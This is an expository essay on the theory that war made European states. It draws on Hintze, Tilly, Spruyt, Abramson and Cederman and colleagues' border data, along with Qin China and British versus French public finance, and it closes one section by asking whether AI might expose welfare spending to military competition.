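# Military competition as selection among states, from the making of European states to AI rivalry

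## The claim that war made states

The bellicist theory of state formation (from the Latin *bellum*, war) is the view that war and preparation for war were the main causes of the modern state's size, taxes and administration. It began as an explanation of how European states formed. In the Middle Ages, no European ruler had a state in the modern sense. Kings, bishops, towns and lords held overlapping powers, great lords kept private armies, and the king of England was a vassal of the king of France for his French lands. By the late nineteenth century, a small number of governments, each with its own army, tax service and police, ruled almost all of the continent. According to the theory, war and preparation for war caused most of that change.

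A stronger version of the claim adds that war determined which states survived. Rulers who failed to raise money and men from their territories lost those territories to rulers who succeeded, so the states that remained were good at war. If that is right, a government that spent money on its people's comfort while its neighbours spent it on guns risked being conquered.

The German historian Otto Hintze (1861–1940) and the American sociologist Charles Tilly (1929–2008) did most to develop the theory. In an essay of 1902, *La configuración de los estados y el desarrollo constitucional* (Hintze 2005), Hintze linked struggles between states to their internal constitutions. He presented the theory in a lecture at Dresden in February 1906, published in Spanish as *Organización Militar y Organización del Estado* (Hintze 2006). Tilly coined the slogan "war made the state and the state made war".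 In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly 1985), he compared European rulers to racketeers and admitted that his argument came with "no evidence worthy of the name". Others have since tested the theory statistically.

### From rivals to rights

The argument starts from the fear that rulers have of one another because no authority stands above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Hintze thought that conflict between nations had done more than conflict between classes to shape governments from within, and he used Rome to show what happens when rivals disappear. Outside pressure had driven the Roman republic from conquest to conquest and forced it to extend citizenship, because it needed soldiers. Once Rome had conquered the civilised world around it, the pressure eased. Italians no longer had to serve in the legions, provincials and then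 Germanic recruits replaced them, and the western half eventually fell apart. Hintze offered this as one cause of the collapse among many. In modern Europe the pressure never eased in this way. France and the Habsburgs fought over supremacy for almost two centuries, and then the other powers had to hold off Louis XIV.

Rulers under threat need armies. Medieval kings called up vassals who owed them service. Later rulers hired mercenaries for a particular war but gave them no permanent place in the state. From the middle of the seventeenth century, the continental monarchs kept their troops on in peacetime, under officers whom the crown appointed.

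A standing army needs steady money, so the theory also covers extraction, a state's taking of money, goods and service from its population. As early as the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, rulers preparing for war cared more about exact payment from their vassals than about the service itself, and they also borrowed. Tilly observed that a ruler could seize capital or sell off assets in the short run, but in the long run he needed regular taxes and access to lenders, which gave him a lasting interest in the growth of private wealth. On the bellicist view, war raised states' fiscal capacity, the share of national income they are able to collect in taxes.

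Raising and spending revenue in turn requires officials to assess land, collect taxes, and feed and pay the regiments. Hintze's classic case was Prussia, where the provincial police authorities grew out of the army's commissaries, tax councillors also held the title of war councillor, and retired sergeants and disabled veterans filled as many of the lower posts as possible. Historians call this sort of state, organized around taxing and borrowing to pay for war, a fiscal-military state.

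The last step matters most for citizens. People who pay taxes and serve in armies can refuse, or at least make collection expensive. Tilly argued that when they resisted vigorously, rulers made concessions (guarantees of rights, representative institutions, courts of appeal). These concessions then limited how those rulers could tax and fight the next time. Hintze saw the same exchange in two periods. Late medieval princes who were short of cash had to summon assemblies of the estates more often. When Napoleon's mass armies overran the old monarchies, Prussia responded by freeing its serfs and introducing universal military service, and a representative constitution followed some decades later. Hintze thought that people who perform public duties tend to gain public rights in the long run, though he denied that conscription led automatically to equal suffrage.

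His contrasting case was England. Protected by the sea, it needed a navy more than a large army, and a navy is of little use against a ruler's own subjects. England kept its militia and its parliament and never developed the absolute monarchy of the continent.

In Tilly's account, rulers were trying to beat or hold off their competitors, and they created tax offices and courts as by-products, without intending to build a state. These institutions lasted because taxes and debt that rose in wartime seldom fell back to their old level afterwards.

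### Four activities and three paths

Tilly compares governments to organised crime because he defines a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges for protection against it. Many governments fit this definition, since they often provoke the wars they protect their subjects from and are often themselves the largest threat to their subjects' livelihoods. In the long run, governments differ from racketeers in their larger scale, greater efficiency and wider consent. Tilly divides their use of organised violence into four activities, each of which left institutions behind.

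| Activity | What rulers do | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| War making | Eliminate or neutralise rivals outside their territory | Armies, navies and supply services |
| State making | Eliminate or neutralise rivals inside it | Lasting means of surveillance and control |
| Protection | Eliminate or neutralise the enemies of their clients, such as landlords and churchmen | Courts and representative assemblies |
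| Extraction | Acquire the means for the other three | Tax offices and accounts |

"State making" here means only disarming the magnates at home, as the Tudors did when they broke up the English lords' private retinues and razed their fortresses. The activities reinforce one another. A ruler who has disarmed his magnates can tax more, and the added revenue lets him fight longer.

The balance among these activities differed from place to place and shaped the kind of state that emerged. In Spain, where war making outweighed the others, the army became a political force. In Venice and Holland, where protection came first, oligarchies of the protected classes ruled. Tilly's rule of thumb was that the more expensive the activity, the bigger the organisation it left. Brandenburg-Prussia built an immense bureaucracy as it tried to match the armies of much larger neighbours from a small population.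 Holland raised high taxes with a remarkably small bureaucracy, because trade is easier to tax than scattered farms. The number of officials is therefore a poor guide to fiscal capacity.

This is one reason the popular summary of Tilly, "more war, more state", misleads. A 2013 post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva argues against it using his 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*. The book seeks to explain why Europe had such different kinds of states for so long and why they eventually converged. Its explanation depends on what rulers found in their territories when they looked for the means to wage war.

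In coercion-intensive regions there were few cities, and landlords got work out of peasants largely by force. Rulers took men and grain directly or through the landlords, and built large administrations to do so. Russia is the usual example. Capital-intensive regions had many cities and a great deal of trade. Rulers there bargained with merchants, borrowed money and hired soldiers, producing states like Venice. The middle path, which Tilly called capitalised coercion, combined a large rural population with rich lenders and a commercial economy, as in France and England. As wars grew in scale, the advantage passed to states that could raise large standing armies from their own people and pay for them. Merchant republics lacked the men to do this, and agrarian empires lacked the credit. States on the middle path set the terms of war, and the others converged on their form, the national state,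 a centralised organisation with first claim on the use of force over a large, continuous territory.

So a war that weakens a government does not by itself refute Tilly, who would expect mobilisation to break up central power where the social classes or the military technology were unfavourable. Duck of Minerva makes this defence but accepts that the theory would be in trouble if war in Europe had, on the whole, weakened central governments. If the theory allows both outcomes, though, its proponents have to specify beforehand where to expect each one, because "the right configuration of classes" is easy to identify after the event.

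### How a practice spreads

A better way of raising armies that begins in one state can become common among states through elimination, unequal growth or emulation. In elimination, the states without it suffer state death, the loss of independence through conquest, absorption or dissolution. In unequal growth, the states that have it gain land and people while the others survive but become less important. In emulation, rulers copy a successful neighbour. Elimination and unequal growth are both forms of selection among states, a change in the mix of states because some kinds survive or grow more than others. Whether this is Darwinian selection in the strict sense is a separate question. Under emulation, the same states remain but change their practices.

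Elimination, unequal growth and emulation are hard to tell apart by their results. Suppose there are ten equal states, five with big armies and five without. If conquerors eliminate three of the weak states, five of the remaining seven, about 71 per cent, have big armies. If no state disappears but the five strong ones grow until they hold 70 per cent of the population, 70 per cent of people live under a big army. If two of the weak states copy the strong ones, 70 per cent of states have big armies. A historian who compares only the start and the end sees roughly the same change each time. The difference is large for the people concerned, because they lose their state under elimination, whereas emulation changes what their state does.

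Tilly's essay contains all three. Before the twentieth century, he wrote, a state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear, and each large war generally left fewer national states than had entered it. Princes who could afford the costly new armies after about 1500 conquered new territory. He also quoted the political scientist George Modelski on imitation, including Peter the Great's rebuilding of Russia on Dutch models. Hintze's examples are mostly of copying. Burgundy and Austria imitated the standing companies of Charles VII of France. Spain and the German lands modelled their infantry on the Swiss, and in 1872 France adopted universal military service from Germany, which had just defeated it.

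A military practice can fail to spread even when every ruler knows that it wins battles. A peasant militia worked in England, where many country people were free, but the French version produced unreliable soldiers. Arming the countryside also looked dangerous in a society of lords and dependent peasants, and Louis XI gave up the experiment and hired Swiss mercenaries.

### What competition leaves for the people

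Hintze took a bleak view of what this meant for subjects. The absolute monarchies claimed to serve the public good, but by that they meant preserving and strengthening the state, not the happiness of its subjects. He borrowed the English philosopher Herbert Spencer's contrast between a military type of society, which puts fighting power ahead of freedom and welfare, and an industrial type, which exists for the sake of freedom and welfare. Spencer expected the industrial type to win out gradually if wars became rare. Hintze, speaking eight years before the First World War, saw that commerce had grown greatly while readiness to fight had not declined, and he predicted a mixture of the two types.

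"Welfare" covers too much in that contrast. An example that Tilly borrowed from Frederic Lane, an economic historian of Venice, helps separate its meanings. A prince needs 50 megapounds to hold off his enemies and keep his subjects in line, and he collects 75. Lane called the extra 25 tribute. A monarch who owns the government will try to maximize the tribute. Managers who own it will spend the money on their own wages, and citizens, if they ever owned it, would want the surplus kept small. Lane left aside what happens when a neighboring prince who also collects 75 spends all of it on his army. The first prince may then need more than 50, and the obvious source is the surplus, whoever was benefiting from it.

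Leaving aside what rulers spend on themselves, a state's budget *R* has three parts:

*R* = *A* + *S* + *W*

*A* is spending on arms and investment, such as soldiers' pay, fortresses, arsenals and roads. *S* is instrumental welfare spending, which goes to citizens and also adds to the state's power, such as the schooling of future soldiers and workers. *W* is pure welfare spending, which goes to citizens and adds nothing to power; a pension for people too old to work or fight comes close.

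Power depends only on *A* and *S*, so moving a coin from *W* to *A* always makes the state stronger. Moving a coin from *S* to *A* makes it stronger only if the last coin spent on guns added more power than the last coin spent on schools. Past some point it does not, because sick recruits make poor use of guns. A ruler who cared only about power would therefore cut *W* to zero but keep funding *S* until another coin added as much power there as in *A*. On this reasoning, military competition puts pressure only on pure welfare spending. It can even increase instrumental welfare spending if rivals show that schooling wins wars.

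Military competition constrains a state more when its margin of safety is smaller. If a state collects 100 in revenue and needs 80 to deter its neighbours, it can spend the other 20 as it likes. If the neighbours arm and it needs 95, only 5 is left. Being on an island or behind a mountain range widens the margin.

Whether spending counts as *S* or *W* depends on its effect, not its motive, so the two are hard to separate in practice. A ruler may open a hospital out of piety and get healthier conscripts. If bread for the poor costs 5 and prevents a tax revolt that would have cost 8, it adds to the state's power even though it trains nobody. Much of what Tilly's rulers conceded in bargaining may have strengthened their states in the same way. A primary school takes fifteen years to add to the state's power, so a treasury that expects an invasion next spring sees it as pure welfare.

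Three questions follow. Did war select states in this way, did rulers mostly copy one another, or was something other than war the main cause? How did states that spent on their people fare, especially those that spent more than their power required? And does artificial intelligence change the tradeoff? Instrumental welfare spending exists because armies have needed healthy recruits and treasuries have needed skilled taxpayers. If machines came to do most of the fighting and most of the taxable work, much of *S* would become *W* and face the competitive pressure it had previously escaped.

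## City-states, leagues, empires and territorial states, 1000 to 1800

Tilly estimated in his 1990 book that Europe had about 200 independent political units in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918, as cited in *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023). *State-formation* (Theopolis Institute, 2011), a post about his 1975 book, gives 500 units in 1500 and "twenty-something" four centuries later. The number for 1500 depends on whether small units, such as a German abbey that collected its own tolls, are counted as states.

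In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), the political scientist Scott Abramson mapped European borders from 1100 to 1790. He treated a territory as a state if no foreign army occupied it and it could levy taxes, and he counted lands under one ruler as one state. He found 263 states in 1490 and 215 in 1790, a fall of only 18 per cent in three centuries. If Tilly's figure for 1918 is about right, most of the disappearances came after the French Revolution, when Napoleon merged most of the small German territories into larger ones and when Italy and Germany later unified. Tilly and Abramson define a state differently, so comparing their counts can show only the rough timing.

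During this slow fall, states also disappeared often and new ones took their place. Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state*, which combines border maps with the populations of 2,206 cities between 800 and 1850, estimates that states with at least one city lasted less than a century on average.

### How four kinds of polity raised money and men

Before mass conscription, a government with cash could hire an army for a campaign season, which suited rich cities. Italian cities hired *condottieri*, contractors who brought their own soldiers. Venice's revenue in the fifteenth century was 60 per cent greater than France's and more than double England's or Spain's, according to figures Abramson collects. Genoa put 40,000 men in the field in 1295, while the French army at the end of the Hundred Years War numbered about 14,000. Cities could also borrow more easily than kings.

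The Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns around the Baltic and the North Sea, could also fight kings. But it could not tax its members, and its harshest penalty for a town that refused to pay was expulsion. When it went to war with the Danish crown in 1360, it could not make every town take part. The Swabian League, a similar association in southern Germany, raised more than 12,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry in 1385. Three years later it lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller force, partly because some forty commissioners from the member cities had to agree on each manoeuvre.

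The Holy Roman Empire covered most of German-speaking Europe. The leading princes elected its emperor, who had no general tax. From 1521 the imperial diet, an assembly of princes, prelates and free cities, kept a register of how many horsemen and foot soldiers each member owed, or how much cash in their place. Members often paid late or not at all. Meanwhile they taxed their own subjects, struck their own coins and made alliances with powers outside the Empire.

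The French crown began with a similar difficulty. Because roads were poor, medieval kings had to leave the defence of much of the realm to vassals, who in return could take revenue from the people on their land. In 1439 the crown claimed for itself the *taille*, a direct tax that fell mainly on peasants, and used the money to pay standing companies of cavalry. But it still governed most of the country through local elites until the Revolution, a practice historians call indirect rule.

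In the fifteenth century Venice was richer than France, and a league of towns could sometimes match a king's army. But Venice and the French crown could count on next year's revenue, while the Hansa and the emperor had to ask for it.

### Spruyt's account of why territorial states won

The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt thinks this difference in control decided the outcome. *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt 1994) begins in the early fourteenth century, when in his view feudal lordship, a single European empire and papal rule over Christendom no longer had a chance of prevailing. Three newer forms were then competing for the profits of long-distance trade: the city-state, the city-league and the sovereign territorial state, whose ruler accepts no superior and whose authority stops at a border. Spruyt attributes the territorial state's victory to efficiency, mutual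 recognition and imitation.

The efficiency argument starts from the trouble medieval merchants had doing business. Northern France had roughly 300 local codes of customary law. Perhaps 300 minters struck coins in France and 600 in Germany. England had hundreds of major weights and measures with as many as 25,000 local variants, and lords could profit by manipulating them. All this raised transaction costs, the costs of arranging and enforcing a deal. A king who controlled the courts and the mints could lower these costs and stop free riding, in which members of a group enjoy its protection without paying for it. Trade under such a king brought in more revenue, which increased his capacity to wage war.

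Rulers recognized other powers by making treaties with them. A ruler who signed a treaty with a league could not be sure which towns it bound or whether the league could make them keep it, whereas a king could commit everyone inside his borders. Territorial rulers therefore preferred to deal with one another, which put even rich leagues at a disadvantage.

Imitation and defection followed from the other two. Towns and lords went over to territorial states, and the rulers of other kinds of polity copied those states. In the terms of the bellicist debate, most of this is emulation, and conquest is secondary.

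Spruyt tries to avoid explaining a winner by its virtues after the event. He names the tests beforehand (uniform coinage, measures and courts, and the ability to keep agreements) and then asks which political form met them. A sceptic can still object that anyone who knows France outlasted the Hansa can easily choose tests that France passes. The account also covers the form of states but not their size, so a German prince with 300 square kilometres, a fixed border and no effective superior fits it as well as the king of France does.

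Acharya and Lee (2018), in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, model rulers who recognize one another's borders as a cartel that keeps taxes high by reducing competition in the "market for governance". Suppose two overlords both have a claim on a frontier town. Each has to keep his taxes low or his courts fair, because the town can turn to the other. Once the two agree on a border, the town has only one ruler, and he can charge more. If they are right, the territorial state ended much of the competition for subjects, which had protected ordinary people in a way that competition for land did not.

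### Testing the link between war and borders

Cederman and colleagues tested whether war moved European borders in the way the bellicists suppose. They matched Abramson's maps, which show borders at five-year intervals, to the political scientist Peter Brecke's catalogue of violent conflicts with at least 32 deaths. This gave them 346 wars between states, and their main analysis covers 1490 to 1790. They counted a transfer of land as war-related if the gainer and the loser had fought on opposite sides during the transfer or just before it, and otherwise as peaceful. They put land that no state had claimed in a separate class.

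The chance that two points picked at random in Europe lie in the same state, calculated by summing the squares of each state's share of the land, rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. States that had spent at least a quarter of their time since 1490 at war were much larger than the others, although this comparison covers only states that had survived.

The great powers grew in different ways. Prussia and Russia used war to gain most of the land they took from other states. The Habsburgs acquired much of their early land by marriage, then took Hungary and much other land from the Ottomans after the siege of Vienna in 1683. France gained somewhat more land in peace than in war, counting from 1490.

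Those four are all winners, so Cederman and colleagues also analyzed every state in every five-year period (about 13,700 observations), and then every pair of states (more than three million). The table gives the main effects from the regressions in *War Did Make States*. The totals and the change in the death rate are calculated from the coefficients.

| Relationship | In war | In peace |
|---|---|---|
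| How steeply a state's gains rise with its size | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| How steeply its gains rise with its past gains from war | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| How steeply its gains from a particular rival rise with its size relative to that rival | 1.85 | 0.07 |
| Change in its death rate if its size doubles | −8% | +27% |

The slopes relate logarithms of territory. Because most states gained no territory in most periods, the slopes are useful for comparing war with peace but do not convert neatly into percentages.

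Large states gained more than small ones in peace, and far more in war, and past conquests made further conquests more likely. In peacetime larger states were also more likely to disappear, because many state deaths had nothing to do with war, for example when two dynasties merged. In war smaller states were more likely to disappear. The coefficients imply that war multiplied the death rate of a state of 1,000 square kilometres by about seven and made no difference at around 70,000, roughly the size of today's Irish Republic. Above that size, states were less likely to die in wartime than in peacetime. Size had a weaker effect on the death rate in war than in peace. A state of 300,000 square kilometres had about half the death rate of one of 1,000 in war, but about seven times the rate in peace.

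Some of the results are weaker. When the researchers compared each state only with itself at other times, the effect of past conquests on later gains shrank to a third of its original size and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect survived the equivalent test on pairs of states, at about two-thirds of its original size. The data on pairs also showed that earlier defeats led to later losses. The data on single states did not show this, or that small states lost more land in war.

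The results also did not depend on Russia and Prussia, and adding each country's urban share did not change the main findings. A large majority of the war-related gains appear in peace treaties, so it is less likely that the wars merely coincided with border changes that had other causes.

This evidence is observational. War enlarged states and larger states started more wars, and Cederman and colleagues say they see no way to isolate one direction of cause across the whole process. Their method probably understates coercion, because it counts a weak state that gave up a province under threat as having lost it peacefully. It also leaves out colonies. Above all, it measures power by land, so it cannot show whether the winners taxed their subjects harder or spent less on them. A successful army could even keep taxes down at home. During the Thirty Years' War, Sweden took so much from the German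 lands it occupied that it hardly needed to raise taxes in Sweden.

### Why the typical state stayed small

Abramson had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same maps. The average European state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states pulled that average up. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790.

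A small example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose one state holds 20 per cent of a continent's land and ten others hold 8 per cent each, so the concentration measure is 0.10. If the large state takes half of each neighbour's land, it holds 60 per cent and the others hold 4 per cent each. Concentration rises to 0.38 and the median state's landholding halves, but no state has died. Europe before 1790 was closer to this case than to one in which the large state eliminated the other ten. Counting states gives a Rhineland tower as much weight as France, but most Europeans' lives depended on what happened in the larger states. For them the concentration figure is probably the better guide, though neither measure accounts for population.

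Abramson also found that large states died sooner. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the seventy-fifth percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the twenty-fifth. Between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, siege artillery, new fortifications and drilled infantry made war much more expensive, a change historians call the "military revolution". If those costs had eliminated small states, the link between size and survival should have changed in that period, but he found no sign that it did. Cederman and colleagues answer that he never linked his maps to wars, and that starting in 1100 is too early for Tilly's theory. Their own table confirms his overall finding but shows that it holds only in peace.

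He attributes the number of states to the growth of towns instead. In a belt of cities from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, the number of states went on growing long after it had levelled off elsewhere. Rich townspeople there could pay to keep princes out. Because fragmentation might also have helped towns grow, he used climate to isolate the effect of towns on states. Where temperatures were close to the best for growing wheat, the land could feed more townspeople, and he argues that climate affected the number of states only in this way. In squares of 10,000 square kilometres, a doubling of the urban population added between about 0.4 and 0.9 of a state. The effect stayed much the same when he controlled for estimated income per head, to allow for the possibility that good wheat land also enriched rural lords, who might then have built states of their own.

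The small states of the urban belt were rich enough to hire soldiers, so they were not weak in the sense that matters for a theory of military selection. They could resist conquest until armies became too large for them to hire.

### Marriage and the church

In a 2017 chapter, Philip Gorski and Vivek Sharma accept that the number of states fell but attribute this more to changes in family inheritance than to war. They argue that European monarchs behaved like patriarchs who wanted to extend the family line and gained territory as a by-product. States multiplied with each generation when rulers divided their lands among their sons, but when the eldest son inherited everything, lands accumulated and marriage joined them to others. By Gorski and Sharma's count, the number of ruling dynasties fell from twelve to five between 1300 and 1610.

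The county of Nassau, on the river Lahn in western Germany, illustrates the old rule and its limits. According to Abramson, two brothers who inherited the county split it in 1255, and inheritance divided one half into three in 1303. One of those three parts then conquered the other two, in 1328 and 1394.

Cederman and colleagues reply that conquest may have caused the fall in the number of dynasties, and that many royal marriages appear in the peace treaties that ended wars. They add that a province gained by marriage or treaty usually kept its autonomy, so it yielded less revenue than a conquered one. Marriage could also lead to war. According to a post on Duck of Minerva, the marriage patterns of European dynasties created grounds for conflict every other generation, since a marriage left a foreign house with a claim to the throne. France's peaceful gains after 1490 and the early Habsburg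 acquisitions are still strong evidence for Gorski and Sharma's view that inheritance helped states grow, but war and inheritance were too closely linked to measure exactly how much each contributed.

In a 2020 article on the medieval and religious roots of the European state, the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse argues that war was less central than Tilly assumed and sometimes interrupted the growth of states. She sees the medieval Catholic church as both a rival and a model for rulers. Its popes fought the German emperors and helped to keep Germany and Italy divided. Its courts, written records, taxes and councils were the most developed in Europe, and kings borrowed its methods and often its clerks. They were emulating an organisation whose strength did not rest mainly on an army. The statistical tests for 1490 to 1790 can hardly count against her argument, since most of the borrowing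 happened before 1490. If parliaments copied church councils, this gain for subjects was not purely a concession that rulers made in return for war taxes.

### Qin and the one-survivor outcome

In China, competition among states ended in a single empire. During the Warring States period, which historians usually date from the fifth century BC, seven large kingdoms dominated. Qin, on the western edge, conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC. Cederman and colleagues measured a process in Europe in which conquest supplies the means for more conquest. That process would also have produced one empire there if alliances, rearmament and rough terrain had not interrupted it, and Napoleon and Hitler came close to creating one.

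*War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), by the political scientist Victoria Hui, gives two main reasons why the checks on conquest failed in China. The first is that Qin reformed itself internally. From 356 BC its minister Shang Yang registered households, taxed them directly, conscripted peasants and gave soldiers rank according to the number of enemy heads they took. European kings of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries relied instead on military contractors, loans and the sale of offices, which produced armies quickly but left the crown weaker afterwards. The second reason is diplomacy. Qin's rivals allied against it more than once, but Qin split them with bribes and separate deals.

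Qin was harsh, but Hui observes that the warring kingdoms, Qin included, gave land to families who would farm it, pay tax and serve in the army. This was in effect welfare spending that served the state's own ends. Military competition encouraged it, and the incentive weakened once Qin had no rivals left.

East Asia also provides evidence against the bellicist theory. Cederman and colleagues cite work by Chin-Hao Huang and David Kang on Korea and Japan between 400 and 800, where states formed mainly by learning from others, with little of the warfare that the theory requires.

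### Loose empires and centralised states

A theory of state formation should also explain why war produced centralised government in some regions and tribute empires in others. Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems*, attribute the difference to interaction capacity, which is how quickly and cheaply people, goods and messages can move. They call a region with high interaction capacity a dense system.

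Their model has an imperial centre and a smaller polity that bargain under the threat of war. The polity's territory can yield resources *D*, and the centre is strong enough to demand a share *t* of them. If the local ruler collects the money, he cheats and passes on only a fraction *m* of the centre's share. If the centre sends its own officials, it gets the full share but pays a fixed cost *d* for roads, garrisons and collectors. The polity may also give up control of its foreign policy, which is worth *b* to the centre. These choices produce four possible bargains, shown here with the centre's payoff.

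| | Local ruler pays a transfer | Centre's officials extract |
|---|---|---|
| Polity keeps its foreign policy | Tributary: *mtD* | Informal extractive: *tD* − *d* |
| Polity gives it up | Suzerain: *mtD* + *b* | Departmental: *tD* − *d* + *b* |

The centre prefers to send officials when direct extraction, *tD* − *d*, brings in more than a transfer from the local ruler, *mtD*. This is the same as (1 − *m*)*tD* > *d*. Suppose *D* is 100, *t* is 0.4 and *m* is 0.7, so a transfer brings in 28. If officials cost 20, direct extraction nets 20, and the centre leaves the local ruler in place. If better roads cut the cost to 5, direct extraction nets 35, and the centre sends officials.

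An outside military threat makes control of the polity's foreign policy more valuable, so *b* rises. But *b* appears in both columns of the bottom row and cancels out of the comparison, so war does not make direct rule more attractive to the centre. This contradicts Tilly's view that war drives rulers to extract more. Butcher and Griffiths argue against Tilly that a ruler already wants as much as he can get.

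Competition does change how the smaller polity bargains, because a polity that doubts it can survive alone accepts worse terms. In a thinly connected region the centre offers suzerainty, so competition produces larger and looser empires. In a dense region where the centre already prefers extraction, competition helps it secure those terms, and centralised states result. The claim about dense regions is the least robust part of the model, because it holds if the centre makes the first offer but fails if the smaller polity does.

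Their two historical cases come from the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The Oyo Empire in West Africa had no wheeled transport, and in the nearby Asante Empire caravans covered at most eight to ten miles a day. Oyo's king ruled his capital directly and took tribute from other towns. As pressure from its rivals grew, Oyo failed to centralise and eventually collapsed. Mysore, in densely connected southern India, faced similar pressure, and its ruler Tipu Sultan replaced tax farmers (contractors who collected taxes for a cut) with officials who answered to the capital. Two cases are too few to establish the model, though they can make it plausible, and Oyo and Mysore differed in much besides their roads.

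The model fits the European timing fairly well. Butcher and Griffiths note that travel on land hardly became faster in Europe until the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, while the intensity of great-power war rose and fell. Indirect rule lasted about as long as slow travel did, and so did most of the small states on Abramson's maps. Qin is harder to fit because it governed through appointed officials even though travel was slow there too. The model works for Qin only if the farming population was dense enough to repay the cost of ruling it directly.

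## Taxes and public debt in Britain and France, 1650 to 1815

Britain and France fought each other in seven major wars between 1689 and 1815. For most of that time France had about three times as many people, and Cederman and colleagues found that larger states usually gained more from war. Britain nevertheless did better in most of the wars. The Channel kept French armies out, but Britain still had to pay for a navy and for allies on the continent. By the 1780s it taxed more heavily than France and borrowed at lower interest rates, and historians disagree about why.

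### How Britain raised the money

Money mattered more in war after the military revolution than it had in the Middle Ages. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2012) estimate that Europe's armies, excluding those of Russia and the Ottoman Empire, grew from about 300,000 men in 1550 to more than a million in 1780. Citing the historian John Brewer, they note that even a small English warship cost more than the entire capital of the largest industrial firms.

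Brewer's book *The Sinews of Power* made "fiscal-military state" a standard term. Much of it concerns the Excise, which taxed goods made at home, such as beer, malt, soap and candles. An excise officer followed a fixed round of breweries and workshops, measured the vats and stock, and recorded the figures. A supervisor repeated some of the visits to catch mistakes and bribes. Recruits had to show they could do arithmetic, and the Excise moved officers between districts to keep them from growing too friendly with the brewers. By Brewer's count, the Excise had about 1,200 staff in 1690 and nearly 5,000 in the early 1780s. In 1780 the French crown still relied on tax farmers, and French nobles and clergy had tax exemptions.

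No government could collect enough tax during a war to pay for it, so Britain borrowed. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, trace its method to the war of 1689 to 1697 against France. Parliament began to pass a new tax with each long-term loan and reserve the proceeds for the interest, an arrangement called funded debt. In 1694 the government invited the subscribers to one loan to form the Bank of England. The Bank managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the crown without Parliament's consent. From 1698 a separate fund covered any loan whose tax brought in too little. Britain's borrowing therefore led to new taxes, whereas foreign loans later allowed many Latin American governments to fight without building tax offices.

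British government spending rose from £1.8 million in 1688 to £7.9 million in 1697. With national income at around £41 million, that was a rise from about 4 per cent of income to nearly a fifth. Government debt grew from £1 million to almost £17 million in the same nine years, and reached £78 million by 1750. After the peace, spending fell to £3.2 million in 1700, still far above its 1688 level. Tilly's observation that wartime taxes and debts seldom return to their prewar levels fits Britain well.

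The economic historian David Weir compared the British and French budgets for 1788, on the eve of the French Revolution. The table gives his estimates in round numbers, with approximate populations added.

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 9 to 10 million | 28 million |
| Taxes as a share of national income | 12% | 7% |
| Public debt as a share of national income | 180% | 55% |
| Yearly cost of the debt, as a share of the debt | 3.8% | 7.5% |
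| Share of tax revenue spent on the debt | 56% | 62% |

Relative to income, Britain owed more than three times as much as France, yet payments on the debt took a slightly smaller share of its taxes. Part of what France paid was repayment, because the crown had sold many annuities that ended when the buyer died. Lenders also had reason to charge France more. The crown cut its payments to creditors in 1770 and suspended some payments in 1788, and the revolutionary government cancelled two-thirds of the debt in 1797. Britain did not default after 1688.

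A lower interest rate let a state borrow more for war with the same taxes. In March 1694 the British government raised £1 million at 14 per cent, so it needed £140,000 a year in tax to pay the interest. In 1728 it borrowed at 4 per cent, a rate at which £140,000 a year would pay the interest on £3.5 million. The extra £2.5 million would have built about forty ships at the price of HMS *Victory*, a 100-gun warship launched in 1765 that cost around £63,000. Or it would have paid the wages of 50,000 infantry privates for four years, at eight pence a day each, but not their food, muskets or transport.

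### Why anyone lent to a king

Tilly placed Britain and France on the same path of capitalised coercion, so the difference between their debts needs another explanation. North and Weingast attribute the difference to the limits that Parliament put on the crown.

One reason for a king to repay a loan is his reputation, since a king who cheats his lenders this year may find none next year. But this restrains him only if he expects to be king next year. Suppose he owes £100,000, and his good name is worth £130,000 to him in future loans. If his throne is safe, he repays. If an invasion leaves him a 70 per cent chance of keeping it, his good name is worth only £91,000, and he gains more by keeping the money. Lenders should therefore expect a king to default in a war that threatens his throne, which is when he most needs to borrow.

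The Stuart kings gave lenders good reason to doubt that the crown would keep its promises. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal, and each year he made his lenders renew the loan. The crown repaid them in 1628. In 1640 Charles I's government seized £130,000 in bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety, bankrupting many of them. Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt in 1672. The Stuarts could also dismiss judges who ruled against them, and until 1641 a special royal court enforced rules that they had made without Parliament.

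In 1688 Parliament's leaders replaced James II with William and Mary and, in the settlement that followed, took most of these powers away from the crown. Only Parliament could now raise new taxes. It could also veto spending and audit the accounts, and the crown could no longer remove judges at will. William accepted these limits partly because Parliament agreed to vote enough revenue to run the government, which allowed him to fight France.

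Parliament could have cheated lenders too. North and Weingast argue that it had less reason to, because it represented people with wealth, and less opportunity, because the crown, both houses and the courts would all have had to agree. They also point out that prices in 1750 were slightly lower than in 1688, so the government had not repaid its creditors in money that had lost value.

Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast extended the argument to rivalry between great powers in *The Democratic Advantage* (2003). They argue that a government that lenders can punish through a legislature can borrow more, and at lower rates, than an unaccountable one. It can then spread the cost of a war over decades instead of imposing ruinous taxes during the fighting, so its economy suffers less over a long rivalry. They apply this to Britain's contest with France and to the Cold War between the United States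 and the Soviet Union. The British case is the stronger evidence, because the Soviet economy had weaknesses unrelated to credit.

The Dutch Republic is a problem for explanations of military power based on taxes and credit. Before 1688 it borrowed at 4 per cent, while the English crown paid between 6 and 30 per cent. By the end of the eighteenth century it raised more tax per head than Britain, measured in days of wages, but with only about two million people it had long since stopped competing with the great powers.

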